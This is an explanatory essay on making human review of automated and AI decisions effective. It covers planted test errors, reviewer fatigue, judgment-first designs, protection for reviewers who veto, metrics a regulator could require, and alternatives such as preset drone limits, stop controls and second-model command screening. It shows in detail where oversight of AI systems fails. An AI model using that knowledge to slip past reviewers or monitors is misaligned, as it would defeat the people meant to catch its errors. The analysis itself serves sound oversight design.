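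Screeners who score well on planted pictures may still miss real threats. They can learn what planted pictures look like, and the picture library contains only threats that somebody thought of. In 2015 the American press reported that undercover government testers had smuggled mock weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners had worked with planted images for years. Some of those items went past body scanners and pat-downs, so the X-ray operators weren't responsible for every failure.

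In the earlier welfare office example, the more accurate software makes five errors in 1,000 refusals. Planting 20 fake refusals with known mistakes would raise the share of wrong cases from 0.5% to about 2.5%, and reviewing them would cost about 1 unit. If the catch rate then rose from 60% to 70%, reviewers would prevent another 10 units of harm. That benefit is well above the cost of reviewing the planted cases, but far too small to make up for the 134 units the office lost by reviewing such accurate software.

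Planted cases also make it easier to pay reviewers for effort. The office knows the right answers, so it can pay a bonus for each planted error caught, and the bill doesn't grow as the software improves. An army using planted cases would have to make sure that its system could never act on a planted target, even if the operator approved it.

Reviewers also need fewer cases when they are tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who correctly cleared 83% of healthy patients' mammograms early in the morning but only 72% late in the morning. For reviewers approving AI decisions, this resembles a rise in the wrongful veto rate from 17% to 28%. EU rules normally require airport screeners to take a ten-minute break after 20 minutes of viewing a continuous flow of images.

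Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks an expert's recent accuracy and sends them fewer cases when it falls. It beat ordinary learning to defer, but only with simulated experts. To use it, a real office would have to find out quickly whether each decision was right. A daily limit on each caseworker's cases is easier to run, though it costs money. A caseworker who needs ten minutes per refusal can check 42 in a seven-hour day, so an office with 200 refusals a day needs five caseworkers.

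### Keeping reviewers independent

An alert reviewer may still adopt the AI's view, so some systems have people record their own judgment first. In PRAIM, radiologists read each scan without the AI's warnings. If they found nothing but the software rated the scan highly suspicious, it showed an alert. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all the cancers in the AI group. (The second radiologist might have caught some of these anyway.)

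Recording an answer first can also make people less willing to change it. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to give a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The fact-checkers studied by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky already trusted themselves too much. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. Judgment-first review therefore suits people who tend to rubber-stamp the AI's answers, but may worsen the decisions of people who tend to overrule them. It also requires reviewers to do the whole task themselves, which loses most of the time the AI could save.

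In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested lighter ways of forcing people to think. They asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. These people followed wrong suggestions less often than people who got a suggestion with an explanation, but they still followed many. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an employer that chooses software by staff ratings may end up with a less effective design.

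Explanations are more popular but can make reviewers' decisions worse. EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. They chose worse treatments when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

None of these prompts gives the reviewer any new information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* shows that when the AI is fairly weak and partly relies on the same evidence as the reviewer, hiding its answer can produce better decisions, because the reviewer can't count that evidence twice. In an interview with MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, Alex Moehring suggested training the AI to concentrate on information the reviewer isn't using, which might make it less accurate alone but more useful to the reviewer. Giving the reviewer another source is often easier. For example, a targeting team could have one analyst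 identify each building from maps and business listings without seeing the database's label for it.

Feedback on past decisions may do little to improve reviewers' judgment. Of the statements the fact-checkers called definitely false, 29% were true, even though they saw the correct answer after every statement. Feedback may work better over months than over 30 statements. An office should check approvals as well as vetoes. If it investigates only vetoes, its staff will soon learn that approving is safer.

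Reviewers also need protection when they refuse to approve a decision. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers could change the result, but the EDPS reports that some managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent welfare recipients automated debt notices, staff had targets for the number of notices, and many sent them without proper review.

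Nobody appears to have measured how much legal protection changes what reviewers do. A sensible rule would ban punishment for any veto made in good faith, even a mistaken one, and have reviewers report to someone other than the manager who bought the software. Protecting every veto also protects a reviewer who blocks everything, so the employer needs to judge reviewers by their record over many cases. Soldiers are harder to protect because, although they may refuse a clearly unlawful order, they risk punishment if a court later decides that the order was lawful.

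### What a regulator could measure

Many laws let an organisation prove that it reviewed a decision by producing a signature. A regulator could instead ask for evidence of how well the reviewers perform. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. That is the right aim, but harm is often hard to observe, so a regulator would mostly have to rely on catch rates, wrongful veto rates and review times.

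Planted errors measure a reviewer's catch rate. Twenty a month are too few to judge one reviewer, because someone who really catches 60% will often score from 50 to 70%. After a year, with 240 planted errors, the score will usually be within three or four points of the true rate. To estimate the wrongful veto rate, a second person can investigate a random sample of vetoes and approvals, perhaps by phoning the applicants. Computer logs record the times.

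A veto rate alone can be misleading. PRAIM's software tagged 154,891 scans in the AI group as normal, and radiologists sent 8,032 of them, about 5%, for further discussion. Clinics called back 1,905 of those women and found cancer in 20, or one cancer for about every 95 women called back. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. We also don't know what share of the software's missed cancers the radiologists caught, because the study did not count the cancers that both missed.

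A low veto rate is just as ambiguous. The Polish advisers changed fewer than one in 100 of the software's classifications. The rate would be that low if the software were perfect, but also if managers forbade changes.

Review times that rise with difficulty are a better sign of real review than a high average. Radiologists in PRAIM typically spent 16 seconds on a scan tagged as normal, 30 on an untagged one and 99 on one that triggered an alert, so a fixed minimum of 30 seconds would have wasted their time on the easy scans. If reviewers spend only a second or two on every file, as at Cigna, they aren't reading the files.

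Organisations will try to look good on any measure used to judge them. An office that writes its own test cases can make them easy, so the regulator or an independent auditor should supply them. Armies could run the tests during exercises and report the results to a legislature in secret.

### What can replace approval

If a person can't review an action usefully or in time, the organisation can set limits in advance. A commander might authorise a drone to attack only rocket launchers, in a set area and for a set time. These limits hold even when the enemy jams the radio link and nobody is watching. A commander who strikes soon after a launcher is sighted can set a much smaller area, because a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 140 square kilometres after ten minutes, but within about 5,000 after an hour. Limits don't help if the drone mistakes a farm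 truck inside the area for a launcher, so they work best for targets that are easy to recognise and in places with few civilians. A welfare office can also let its software grant benefits only up to a certain amount, and a company can confine an AI agent to a test copy of its files.

Supervision with a stop control works well when harm builds up slowly. If a fault causes one wrong refusal a day, a supervisor who notices after a week can stop the software and correct the seven refusals. It is a poor safeguard when one action can be disastrous or when people can't take over safely. EDPS cites Boeing's 737 MAX, an airliner with an automatic system that could push its nose down unexpectedly. Pilots could switch the system off, but they knew little about it, and two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The crew in the second crash switched it off, but the plane was flying so fast that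 they couldn't adjust the tail by hand.

A second automated check is fast enough for almost any decision. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with an AI as the second reader found about as many cancers as two radiologists, and so did the AI alone, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that, in the same study, adding the AI to two radiologists who did not see its results worked better than the usual two readers. Programmers already use a similar check in Claude Code's auto mode, where a second model screens commands that users once had to approve.

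A second AI reviewer, like a human one, adds little if it is likely to make the same mistakes as the first AI. It also cannot replace people who might refuse an unlawful order.
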